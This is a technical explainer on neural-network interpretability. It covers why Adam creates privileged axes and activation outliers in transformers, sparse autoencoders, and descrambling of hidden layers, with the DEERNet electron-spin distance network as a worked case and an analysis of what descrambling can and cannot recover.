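The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed the loss. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks that read and write it. When all blocks shared one rotation, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the same activations had outliers like the original model's when expressed in the coordinates used inside the blocks. When every connection had a different rotation, only small outliers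 remained. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need these special axes to work well. The outliers seem to build up when all blocks compute in the same coordinates.

This left Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, as the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation they knew of. They concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had not trained a model without it.

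### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights w by −η∇f(w), where f is the loss on a batch of data and η is the learning rate. Let R be a rotation. The same loss written in rotated coordinates is f(Rᵀw), and its gradient at Rw is R∇f(w). An SGD step from Rw therefore gives

Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the original result, rotated. Rotating and then training gives the same network as training and then rotating.

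Adam keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero, the averages equal the gradient g and its square g². Each coordinate with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, however large its gradient is.

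Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient is (4, 3), and η is 0.1. The rotation R = [0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8] turns the gradient into (5, 0).

| | SGD | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original coordinates | (−0.4, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Step in the rotated coordinates | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Rotated step, converted back by Rᵀ | (−0.4, −0.3) | (−0.08, −0.06) |

SGD takes the same step whether or not we rotate the coordinates, but Adam's step changes in length and direction even though the loss is the same. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that Adam still commutes with reorderings and sign flips, because squaring the gradient's coordinates removes their signs and reordering the coordinates only reorders the squares. Adam doesn't commute with a general rotation, which mixes the coordinates before Adam squares them.

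Singh tested this on the query and key matrices of a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Two copies started out computing the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated together in each head. Singh trained both on the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs differed at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the outputs of two copies that differed by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent in relative size. With SGD, the rotation made no more difference than the perturbation. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect what Adam learns even when it doesn't affect the initial function.

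This makes a privileged basis possible but does not show that Adam causes the outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimisers. All five models below used a single normalisation gain and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

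| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also divides by squared-gradient averages | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps. A 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories shows the same contrast. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) exceeded 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

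OrthoAdam gives the cleaner comparison because it keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but computes them in different coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's rule, and converts the step back to the original coordinates. With this change, the outliers disappear with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ordinary coordinates do help Adam in some settings. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained more slowly when Adam used randomly rotated gradients. In the 2024 preprint, rotating all the parameters together slowed GPT-2's training by 16 per cent and a vision transformer's by 96 per cent, but hardly affected ResNet-50. Rotating only among the weights that feed the same neuron did not slow training. A rotation based on the SVD of each layer's gradients, updated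 every 200 steps, made GPT-2 train faster than it did in the ordinary coordinates, so those are not the best coordinates for Adam.

### Other sources of special directions

Adam is not the only cause of outliers. When Kaul and colleagues restored a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381 even with OrthoAdam. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that outliers persist without separate gains, because Adam and the gains can each produce outliers. Restoring the ordinary softmax also raised kurtosis, to 323. In Kaul and colleagues' main comparison of models of this size, most of the outliers that remained with the ordinary softmax and OrthoAdam were at the first token, which attention heads tend to attend to when no other token is relevant.

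Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 1.4-billion-parameter models in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, an optimiser that commutes with rotations because it sets all the singular values of each update to one. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon alone. It fell to 0.04 when they also used a single normalisation gain and added trainable matrices next to the token embeddings, which they still trained with Adam.

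Some directions matter to the computation without being coordinate axes. A transformer's final matrix, the unembedding, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction, and the token's score depends on how far the final residual vector extends along it. If we rotate the residual stream and its weights together, these directions rotate too, so they do not create a privileged basis.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that attention in 12-layer models writes mostly at right angles to the output directions. Rotating the attention values 10 degrees towards those directions increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging values across positions, the ratio was 1.05. Oskin concludes that writing at right angles keeps attention's averaging from blurring predictions. The remaining coordinates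 seem arbitrary, because models reached the same quality in 25 runs with 13 different fixed rotations inserted into the residual stream.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models by removing the direction of the predicted token, then scrambling the 12 highest-variance directions that remained at every generation step. The output first changed at token 1.17 on average. Scrambling 12 random directions instead delayed the first change to about token 23, but random directions usually carry less variance, so scrambling them also moves the activations less. The predicted token's direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. This is weak evidence of special structure, since two random directions in residual streams this wide are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

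### Do the axes carry meaning?

High kurtosis shows that some coordinates have unusually large values, but not that those coordinates represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers are by-products of the optimiser, because they appear in the same coordinates whatever the input.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested meaning more directly in 12 language models. For each neuron of another model, or each linguistic feature such as grammaticality or emotional tone, they chose the single residual-stream axis that correlated with it best on one set of inputs, and measured the correlation on another. They compared the original axes with random rotations and with a rotation trained to maximise the match.

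The original axes did only slightly better than random ones. The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. For linguistic features, their average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. The trained rotation did better than the original axes for every model and every target, by a wide margin for other models and for linguistic features. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as separate ones, so this margin does not come from fitting each feature separately.

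Most of the advantage came from training. In models of five sizes, the difference between original and random axes averaged 0.003 at random initialisation, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end of training. de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam helps pass preferences into the residual stream from feed-forward neurons, which do have an activation function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts that independently trained transformers share axes inside their feed-forward and attention branches but not in the residual stream. The small effect in the stream is evidence against the second half of this prediction, but the large gap to the best rotation shows that little of the shared structure follows the axes.

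### Sparse autoencoders

If meaningful directions do not follow the coordinate axes, rotating the axes may not be enough to find them all. A rotation gives only as many axes as the layer has coordinates. A network may represent more features than that by using directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that looks for such directions. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and then reconstructs x from them:

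f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction per feature, usually of length one. In the standard version, training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is about (−1, 1.73), and both neurons are active. An SAE with these directions as the columns of D and the rows of E, and with b and c equal to zero, computes the inner products −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving f = (0, 2, 0), which reconstructs the vector. But if the first two features both have strength 1, the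 same SAE gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct values, because their directions are not orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a privileged basis in the layer it reads. If we rotate the activations by Q, we can replace the encoder E by EQᵀ, the decoder D by QD and the decoder bias c by Qc, and the SAE gives the same features and the same error. The sparsity penalty makes the axes of the SAE's own feature space preferred. For example, rotating a feature vector from (5, 0) to (4, 3) preserves its length but raises the penalty from 5λ to 7λ. The penalty is lower for sparse descriptions whether or not the network computes with those features, so low reconstruction error alone does not show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

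## How does descrambling make a hidden layer readable?

Descrambling searches for a rotation of a hidden layer's axes that makes the layer's signals readable, keeping the number of axes equal to the number of neurons. *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for networks that process physical measurements. The aim is to recognise a known mathematical operation in each weight matrix, because these networks turn one curve into another and their directions may not match concepts such as a lamp or a striped texture.

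### Why hidden layers come out scrambled

A fully connected network y = σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x)) might map a signal x, measured at successive times, to a curve y over distance. The columns of W₁ follow the time order of x, and the rows of W₂ follow the distance order of y. The rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ correspond to hidden neurons, which have no inherent order. Training starts from random weights, and the loss is the same for every ordering of the neurons, so a plot of W₁ can look like noise even if the layer performs a simple operation. Convolutional layers partly avoid this problem because their outputs inherit an order from the filter's movement across the input.

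The disorder can go beyond a shuffling of neurons. Keeley (2024), in *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem*, gives the example

W = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71].

This matrix only rotates its input by 45 degrees, so rotating its output back by 45 degrees turns the matrix into the identity. Swapping its two rows would not reveal that it is only a rotation.

### Why the search uses rotations

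Amey and colleagues assume that each layer has some transformation P that turns its signals into a form a competent person can read. They want P to be linear, so that transforming a sum of signals gives the sum of the transformed signals, and invertible, so that no information is lost. The candidate matrices form what they call the descrambler group, a subgroup of GL(n), where n is the number of neurons.

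Amey and colleagues chose SO(n), the group of rotations, because its members vary smoothly with a set of real numbers. Reorderings alone would not give an optimiser a continuous path to follow from one to another. The choice of rotations also had a physical reason. A signal and its cosine transform contain the same information and differ by an orthogonal transformation, so a readable form of a physical signal may well be reachable by a rotation.

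### The search, step by step

The first step is to insert P⁻¹P, which equals the identity, after the weight matrix:

y = σ₂(W₂σ₁(P⁻¹PW₁x)).

The output stays the same, and we can now inspect PW₁ instead of W₁.

The second step is to choose a numerical measure of readability. Amey and colleagues suggest several, including periodicity, locality and entropy, and leave the choice to the user. For signals over time they chose smoothness. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the layer's preactivations for each training input, and let D be a matrix that computes second derivatives along the list of neurons. The best P is the one that minimises

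η(P) = ‖DPS‖²,

the sum of the squares of all entries of DPS.

For example, if a layer has four neurons arranged in a ring, the second derivative at each neuron is approximately the sum of its two neighbours' values minus twice its own.

| Signal | Second differences | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| As trained: (0, 2, 1, 1) | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 20 |
| Reordered: (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 8 |
| Rotated: (1.22, 1.22, 1.22, 1.22) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

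The last row shows why P has to work for many signals at once. A rotation can completely flatten any single signal, so flattening one reveals nothing about the layer. But rotations preserve the angles between signals, so no rotation can flatten two perpendicular signals at once. In practice, S covers the whole training set.

Amey and colleagues compute D with Fourier transforms, which also treat the neurons as a ring. With this D, doubling a wave's frequency multiplies its contribution to the score by 16. They apply the criterion to the signals rather than the weights because an interpretable weight matrix need not be smooth. It only has to produce smooth signals from the inputs it actually receives.

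Without a constraint on P, the search would return P = 0, since a signal of zeros is perfectly smooth. Requiring P to be invertible is not enough, because multiplying any P by 0.001 divides the score by a million. Keeley therefore requires P to be orthogonal, since an orthogonal matrix cannot shrink the signals.

SO(n) leaves out half of all reorderings, including the swap of two neurons, which has determinant −1. This does no harm for this criterion when n is even, because shifting every neuron one place around the ring then also has determinant −1 and leaves the smoothness unchanged. Swapping two neurons and then shifting them all is therefore a rotation with the same score as the swap alone.

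The third step is to describe the rotations by numbers that an optimiser can change freely. Amey and colleagues use the Cayley transform,

P = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q),

where Q is antisymmetric, meaning that Qᵀ = −Q. For two neurons, Q = [0, q; −q, 0] and

P = [1 − q², −2q; 2q, 1 − q²] / (1 + q²).

Every value of q gives a rotation. With q = 0, P is the identity, and with q = 0.5 it is [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6], a rotation by about 53 degrees. With q ≈ −0.41, P is the rotation that turns Keeley's example into the identity matrix. No value of q gives a half-turn, but large values come arbitrarily close. For n neurons, Q has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, or 32,640 for a layer of 256. The matrix exponential is the more common way to get rotations from antisymmetric matrices, but its derivatives take a lot of computation and it is less accurate numerically.

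The last step is to follow the gradient. A supplement to the preprint by Amey and colleagues derives it with the chain rule:

∂η/∂Q = −2 (I + Q)⁻ᵀ (DᵀD) P (SSᵀ) (I + P)ᵀ.

The optimiser uses only the part of this matrix that keeps Q antisymmetric. DᵀD and SSᵀ do not change during the search, so the program computes them once. SSᵀ is a sum over training inputs, so the program can process the data in batches, and hardware that can train a network can also descramble it. Amey and colleagues start the search from P = I and use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from recent gradients. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, later found an exact solution for this criterion, which makes the search unnecessary.

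### A rotated view of an unchanged network

To build the rotation into the weights, we would have to replace W₁ with PW₁ and move P⁻¹ past the activation function into W₂. The hidden layers of the main test case use tanh, which allows this only for reorderings with sign flips. Other rotations generally change the function the network computes, as the 45-degree rotation did in the two-neuron ReLU network.

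We can also apply the descrambler P to the activations, after tanh. There is then no nonlinear function between P⁻¹ and W₂, so we can inspect W₂P⁻¹ as the matrix that acts on the rotated activations. But we still cannot move P back through tanh into W₁, so a general descrambler is a way of viewing a layer and not a parameter symmetry. The signals in PW₁x may look simple, but the network then undoes P and applies tanh to the original neurons.

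*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026), however, describes networks whose activation functions commute with rotations. In these networks, rotations on both sides of a layer can reduce its weight matrix to one-to-one connections without changing the network's output.

### The test case: distances from electron spins

DEERNet is a neural network that analyses data from double electron–electron resonance (DEER), a technique structural biologists use to measure distances within proteins and other large molecules. They attach two chemical tags to a molecule, each with an unpaired electron. The electrons interact like small magnets, and microwave pulses reveal an oscillation caused by this interaction. Its frequency is proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags, so doubling the distance makes the oscillation eight times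 slower. *Strategies to identify and suppress crosstalk signals* gives the usual range of measurable distances as 1.5 nanometres up to 6–8 nanometres.

A sample contains many copies of the molecule, which may have different shapes. The measured signal is therefore a sum over distances,

Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr,

where p(r) is the distribution of distances and γ(r, t) is the known signal of a single pair at distance r, averaged over its possible orientations. The experimenter has Γ and wants p. This is an ill-posed problem, because a tiny change in the signal can correspond to a substantial change in the distribution. Real signals also contain noise and a slowly decaying background from electrons on neighbouring molecules. The established remedy, Tikhonov regularisation, looks for a distribution that both fits the signal and is smooth.

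In *Deep neural network processing of DEER data* (2018), Worswick, Spencer and colleagues instead trained networks to do this. The distance distributions of real samples are rarely known, so they generated random ones with up to three peaks, calculated the corresponding signals and added noise and background. A network with two layers of 256 neurons recovered the distributions with an average relative error of 9.0 per cent, and one with five layers reached 6.9 per cent. Networks trained on at most three peaks also recovered a distribution with four, which suggests that they had learned to invert the integral.

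This made DEERNet a good subject for descrambling, since the physics is well understood and the networks are small. The simplest version is

p = logsig(W₂ tanh(W₁x)),

where logsig(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the output positive, as a probability density must be. It has no biases, and Worswick and colleagues had found that leaving them out made no difference to accuracy. The input and output each have 256 points. Amey and colleagues could reduce the hidden dimension from 256 to 80 by dropping singular values too small to matter.

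### The first layer: three filters in one matrix

The raw W₁ has no visible structure, but after descrambling it shows an interlocking pattern of waves, which suggests that the layer operates on frequencies. To examine this, Amey and colleagues took the Fourier transform of both the input and the output. If F converts a signal into its frequencies, then FPW₁F⁻¹ shows how much each input frequency contributes to each output frequency. If the layer only strengthened or weakened frequencies, this matrix would have non-zero entries only on its diagonal.

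Three operations are visible in the descrambled layer. It acts as a low-pass filter, removing high frequencies and so suppressing noise. It also has a notch at zero frequency that blocks the non-oscillating part of the signal, which removes most of the background. Between these limits, the large matrix entries follow a cubic curve instead of the diagonal, so the layer appears to move each frequency to a position proportional to its cube root.

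The cube root makes physical sense because frequency is proportional to 1/r³, so its cube root is proportional to 1/r. Oscillations from pairs 2 and 4 nanometres apart differ in frequency by a factor of eight, but after the rearrangement they differ by a factor of two, as the distances do. All three operations are linear, so a single matrix can perform them. The paper describes the cube root more cautiously than the filters. The evidence for it is that the pattern matches a cubic curve drawn over it.

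### The second layer: from oscillations to distances

If the first layer cleans the signal but leaves it as a function of time, the second layer has to convert it into a function of distance. For this layer, Amey and colleagues looked for a rotation that smooths both the activations leaving tanh and the matching dimension of W₂. The hidden layer therefore has two separate descramblers, one for the signals entering tanh and one for those leaving it.

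The descrambled W₂ maps faster oscillations to shorter distances and slower ones to longer distances. Keeley adds that the matrix looks like the pseudo-inverse of the DEER integral. A pseudo-inverse is the standard matrix for undoing a linear operation as well as possible.

Amey and colleagues applied SVD to the descrambled matrix because its rows and columns were approximately perpendicular to one another. The input directions were slightly distorted sine waves, which the researchers compare to frequency-division multiplexing, where several messages are sent through one channel at different frequencies, as radio stations do. The output directions resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a family of curves that oscillate between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. The second and third are 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x, and each higher degree adds another crossing of zero.

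The polynomials suggest how the network handles an ill-posed problem. A grid of 256 points could represent polynomials of much higher degree than those in W₂. Because the layer combines only the lower-degree ones, it cannot produce very jagged curves, so its output is somewhat smooth however noisy its input is. The final logsig function then turns combinations of these curves into the peaks of a distance distribution. Amey and colleagues do not know why training led to Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

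They say that SVD is informative only after descrambling, but this holds for just one side of each matrix. If W₂ = UΣVᵀ, then

W₂Pᵀ = UΣ(PV)ᵀ.

Descrambling changes V, which contains the input directions, but leaves U and the singular values unchanged. The sine waves therefore depend on the descrambler. The polynomials are the columns of U, which already follow the distance axis, so they also appear in the SVD of the raw matrix.

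### Checking the interpretation

DEERNet estimates its uncertainty by comparing the outputs of 100 networks that start from different random weights. Amey and colleagues report that descrambling led to the same interpretation for all of them, apart from shifts around the ring of hidden neurons, overall signs and the phases of individual frequencies. Some of these differences are inevitable because negating or shifting a signal does not change its smoothness score. The agreement makes it unlikely that the patterns are accidents of one training run, but the smoothness criterion may still have influenced them, since it was the same every time.

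The second check was to build a replacement for the network by hand. For the first layer, they used two standard digital filters, each of which computes its output as a weighted sum of nearby input values. One removed the zero-frequency background and the other removed noise, with cut-off frequencies chosen to roughly match the patterns in W₁. They combined the cube-root rearrangement and the conversion to distances into one matrix T. Let the columns of G be clean simulated signals and the columns of R the distance distributions that produced them. T minimises

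‖TG − R‖² + λ‖T‖²,

which gives T = RGᵀ(GGᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The first term penalises errors, and the second keeps T from magnifying noise.

The filters removed the noise and background from a simulated signal, and T then gave a distribution that agreed reasonably well with the known true one. The replica performed similarly to the network across a large collection of inputs, although the filters' cut-offs sometimes needed adjustment. Amey and colleagues say that each adjustment had a physical explanation. They also note the irony that interpreting the network seems to make it unnecessary, because anyone can now apply the same filters and transformation directly.

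The replica shows that filtering followed by a regularised inversion is enough for the task. It is weaker evidence that the network rearranges frequencies by their cube roots or uses Chebyshev polynomials, because T comes from simulated data and not from the weights of W₂. Any good inversion would pass this test, whether or not the network does either.

### Deeper networks

The supplement to the preprint by Amey and colleagues also describes a three-layer DEERNet. Its first and last layers resembled those of the two-layer network. The middle layer received sine waves and reversed the phases of some frequencies but not others, which at first seemed pointless.

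They proposed an explanation from group theory. The group O(n) consists of two pieces: the rotations, with determinant +1, and the transformations that include a reflection, with determinant −1. No continuous path within the group connects them. They treated the inversion of the DEER integral as an orthogonal transformation, and suggested that a network might start near the wrong piece and need the middle layer to reach the other. They called this "group embedding". To test it, they checked the determinant of the weight matrix, which was negative, as they expected.

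This is weak support, because a random matrix has an even chance of a negative determinant, and nothing confines the weights to O(n) during training, so the determinant can pass through zero and change sign. Keeley, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later gave a different account after descrambling networks with three to five layers. The first and last layers did the same work as in the two-layer network. The Fourier transform made the matrices in between diagonal, which is typical of a convolution, and Keeley infers that they probably remove more noise. Their phase changes seemed arbitrary, and later layers often reversed them, so Keeley concludes that these changes have "no clear purpose".

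### A different criterion for speech

Smoothness is a reasonable criterion only if readable signals should be smooth. Amey and colleagues also descrambled the first layer of a network that removes noise from speech recordings. The network's input lists the strengths of 129 frequencies in each of eight successive time windows, 1,032 numbers in all. There is no reason for neighbouring numbers in this list to be similar.

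For a network whose inputs and outputs are both lists of frequencies, Amey and colleagues suggest making the layer's output resemble its input as closely as possible. The weight matrix should then have its largest entries on the diagonal. The criterion can maximise either the sum of the diagonal entries of PW or the sum of their squares. In Keeley's two-neuron example, the diagonal entries of the raw matrix add up to 1.41, and their squares make up half the sum of all squared entries. The correct rotation raises the diagonal sum to 2 and the share of the squares to 100 per cent. The search again uses the Cayley transform, with a different gradient.

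The preprint's supplement describes how Amey and colleagues arrived at this criterion. The raw weights looked like noise, but the rows contained a faint pattern that repeated every 129 entries, the length of one time window. When the researchers averaged the eight blocks, they found that the layer mostly rejected some frequencies and passed on combinations of others. A matrix that only did this would become almost diagonal after the right rotation.

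Maximising the squared diagonal entries moved only about 50 per cent of the matrix's norm onto the main diagonal, and most of the rest collected on parallel diagonals belonging to the other time windows. The main diagonal acts as a gentle low-pass filter. The other diagonals seem to average or cancel the same frequency across windows, but Amey and colleagues left it to specialists in signal processing to identify the exact operation.

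Other criteria suit other kinds of data. For example, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also optimises an orthogonal matrix, but does so to split a model's activations into separate groups of features.

### The expertise it takes

The search for P is automatic, but a person has to interpret the result. Amey and colleagues call the amount of specialist knowledge they needed "discomfiting". To interpret the first layer, they had to think of applying a Fourier transform to a pattern of waves, recognise the filters, and connect a cubic curve to the physics of electron spins. They concede that the descrambled matrix may still mean nothing to a non-specialist, but point out that nobody could read the original. Keeley calls the interpretations subjective and dependent on prior knowledge of the problem, and presents the hand-built replica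 as a response to this.

Amey and colleagues recommend first using other methods to find out what each layer does, then descrambling its weights to see how it does it. They hope that networks will eventually reveal new mathematics, but by 2021 they had found only mathematics that was already known. They also limit their conclusions to small networks and say that larger ones might learn different strategies in different training runs.

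## What can descrambling recover, and what can it not?

Sule and colleagues found an exact solution for the smoothness criterion that needs only two eigendecompositions. Their formula also lets us tell which features of a descrambled matrix come from the network and which come from the criterion. Some of the most striking features of the descrambled matrices of DEERNet, a network that recovers distances between electron spins, come from the criterion.

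### The exact solution

The criterion scores a rotation P by the roughness of the rotated signals, η(P) = ‖DPS‖². The columns of S are the layer's preactivations, and D computes second derivatives along the list of neurons. Two sets of perpendicular unit vectors determine the rotation that minimizes η.

The eigenvectors t₁, …, tₙ of DᵀD are signal shapes, ordered from smoothest to roughest. Their eigenvalues ω₁ ≤ … ≤ ωₙ measure roughness, since ‖Dtᵢ‖² = ωᵢ. The shapes depend only on D, so they are the same for every network.

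The eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of SSᵀ are the principal components of the preactivations, ordered from strongest to weakest by their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Unlike ordinary PCA, this version does not subtract the mean first.

A rotation P turns each component uⱼ into a mixture of shapes. If mᵢⱼ = (tᵢ · Puⱼ)² is the share of shape i in that mixture, the score is the sum over all i and j of

ωᵢ λⱼ mᵢⱼ.

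Because P preserves lengths and angles, the shares in every row and every column of the table m add up to one. A weighted sum over such a table reaches its minimum at a table of zeros and ones, which means that each component becomes a single shape. We still have to choose the pairs. Giving the smoother shape to the stronger of two components saves (λ₁ − λ₂)(ω₂ − ω₁) compared with the reverse, and this is never negative. The best P therefore turns the strongest component into the smoothest shape, the second strongest into the second smoothest, and so on:

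P = t₁u₁ᵀ + … + tₙuₙᵀ = TUᵀ,

where T and U have the shapes and the components as their columns. The lowest possible score is ω₁λ₁ + … + ωₙλₙ.

Sule and colleagues prove the formula differently, using a relaxed eigenvalue problem, and point out that the score is a case of the Brockett cost function, which mathematicians use to match graphs. They also prove that some sequence of best descramblers converges to a fixed matrix as the training set grows, provided no two components are equally strong.

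With this criterion, descrambling performs PCA on the preactivations and then redraws the components as fixed shapes, although Amey and colleagues presented it as an improvement on PCA.

### Three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons in a row, with

D = [1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1],

and suppose their signals are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 1, 4 and 9. The squared lengths of D's columns are 2, 6 and 2, so the score before descrambling is 2·1 + 6·4 + 2·9 = 44. Reordering the neurons can lower it to 32, by putting the quietest one in the middle. The exact solution does better:

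| Shape | Roughness ω | Component that takes this shape | Variance λ | Cost ωλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | Neuron 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Slope, (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 | Neuron 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bump, (1, −2, 1)/√6 | 9 | Neuron 1 | 1 | 9 |

The total is 13, and the descrambler is

P = [0.41, 0.71, 0.58; −0.82, 0, 0.58; 0.41, −0.71, 0.58].

Each column shows how the rotation distributed one original neuron's signal across the three positions. For example, neuron 3's signal now appears equally at all three. The original neurons varied independently, but each position is now a mixture of all of them.

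We can reverse the sign of any column without changing the score. This gives 2³ = 8 equally good answers in O(3), four of which are rotations.

The ring of neurons that Amey and colleagues use allows far more freedom. Its smoothest shape is the constant. After that, the shapes come in pairs, first a sine and a cosine with one cycle around the ring, then a pair with two cycles, and so on. The two waves in a pair are equally rough, so we can rotate them into each other, which shifts the phase of that frequency, or reflect one of them. With 80 hidden neurons there are 39 such pairs, so the criterion leaves 39 angles undetermined.

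### Where the waves come from

The formula lets us write out what a descrambled layer does to an input x:

PWx = (u₁ · Wx) t₁ + … + (uₙ · Wx) tₙ.

The bracketed numbers are the layer's principal-component scores, which depend on the weights and the data, but the shapes that multiply them depend on neither. On a ring, these shapes are waves, so the output side of any descrambled matrix consists of waves, whatever the network has learned.

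The clearest case is a layer with whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one. The covariance of the preactivations is then WWᵀ. If W has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, its output directions U are the principal components, and

PW = TUᵀUΣVᵀ = TΣVᵀ.

The descrambler replaces the output directions U with the shapes T and leaves the gains Σ and the input directions V unchanged. Sule and colleagues prove this in the limit of a large dataset, for layers with distinct singular values and no more outputs than inputs. Descrambling a matrix of random numbers would produce the same smooth shapes.

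Descrambling can even make a readable matrix harder to read. The three signals in the example could come from whitened inputs and the weight matrix W = [1, 0, 0; 0, 2, 0; 0, 0, 3], which multiplies each input by its own factor. After descrambling it becomes

PW = [0.41, 1.41, 1.73; −0.82, 0, 1.73; 0.41, −1.41, 1.73],

in which every input appears to feed a smooth pattern across the layer.

With the exact solution, an output frequency in the Fourier plot of DEERNet's first layer indicates only a component's rank. The constant represents component 1, the waves with one cycle represent components 2 and 3, and the waves with ten cycles represent components 20 and 21. The cubic curve in the plot therefore means that successively weaker components of the layer respond to input oscillations whose frequency grows roughly as the cube of the component's rank. This regularity in the weights and the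 data may well reflect the 1/r³ law of the physics. Amey and colleagues took the curve as a sign that the layer rearranges frequencies by their cube roots, but it does not show that the hidden layer carries a signal with a rescaled frequency axis.

### What every rotation preserves

A rotation on the output side of W cannot change the matrix WᵀW, because

(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW.

Each entry of WᵀW is the inner product of two columns of W and measures how similarly two inputs affect the hidden layer. WᵀW contains the squared gains and the input directions of the SVD. It is the same for all rotated copies of W, and any two matrices of the same size with equal WᵀW differ only by an orthogonal matrix on the left, so WᵀW identifies the orbit of W under O(n).

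For fixed data and a fixed criterion, the descrambled matrix depends only on WᵀW. If we replace W with RW for some orthogonal matrix R, the signals become RS, their components become RU, and the descrambler becomes TUᵀRᵀ. The product is TUᵀRᵀRW = TUᵀW, the same matrix as before, apart from the signs and phases that the criterion leaves open.

Yet W and RW generally belong to networks that compute different functions. The position of the neuron axes determines which combinations of inputs tanh compresses, and the descrambled matrix does not show that position. An analyst who keeps P can multiply by Pᵀ to recover the original weights, but they are as hard to interpret as they were before descrambling.

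Amey and colleagues' other criterion is to maximise the sum of the diagonal entries of PW. For a square matrix W, this leads more directly to the same invariant. Over O(n), the maximum is at P = VUᵀ, which gives PW = VΣVᵀ, the symmetric square root of WᵀW. The calculation uses neither the training data nor a list of preferred shapes. For the speech network, however, they maximised the squares of the diagonal entries, and this formula does not hold for that criterion.

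### Singular vectors without descrambling

Only the hidden side of a matrix has to be descrambled before SVD is informative. The first layer's input directions and the second layer's polynomials can therefore be read from the raw weights. In 2024, Keeley repeated the overly broad claim that SVD is informative only after descrambling.

Sule and colleagues confirmed this for the polynomials. They computed the principal components of the second layer's preactivations across the dataset, just before the final logsig function, without descrambling anything. The strongest five looked like a family of orthogonal polynomials, alternating between odd and even functions. They then shifted and rescaled the components and took their inner products with the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials. The large values lay in a band around the diagonal, so each component seems to be a mixture of a few Chebyshev polynomials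 of neighbouring degree. This is stronger evidence that the output is smooth than that the polynomials are specifically Chebyshev.

The sine waves on the other side of the second layer are much weaker evidence. In the 2021 analysis, the second descrambler had to smooth both the activations leaving tanh and the hidden dimension of W₂. If W₂ = UΣVᵀ, the requirement to smooth W₂ alone leads to P = TVᵀ, which turns the input directions into exact waves for any W₂. Amey and colleagues interpreted these waves as frequency-division multiplexing, but this requirement would have produced them even in a network that didn't use multiplexing.

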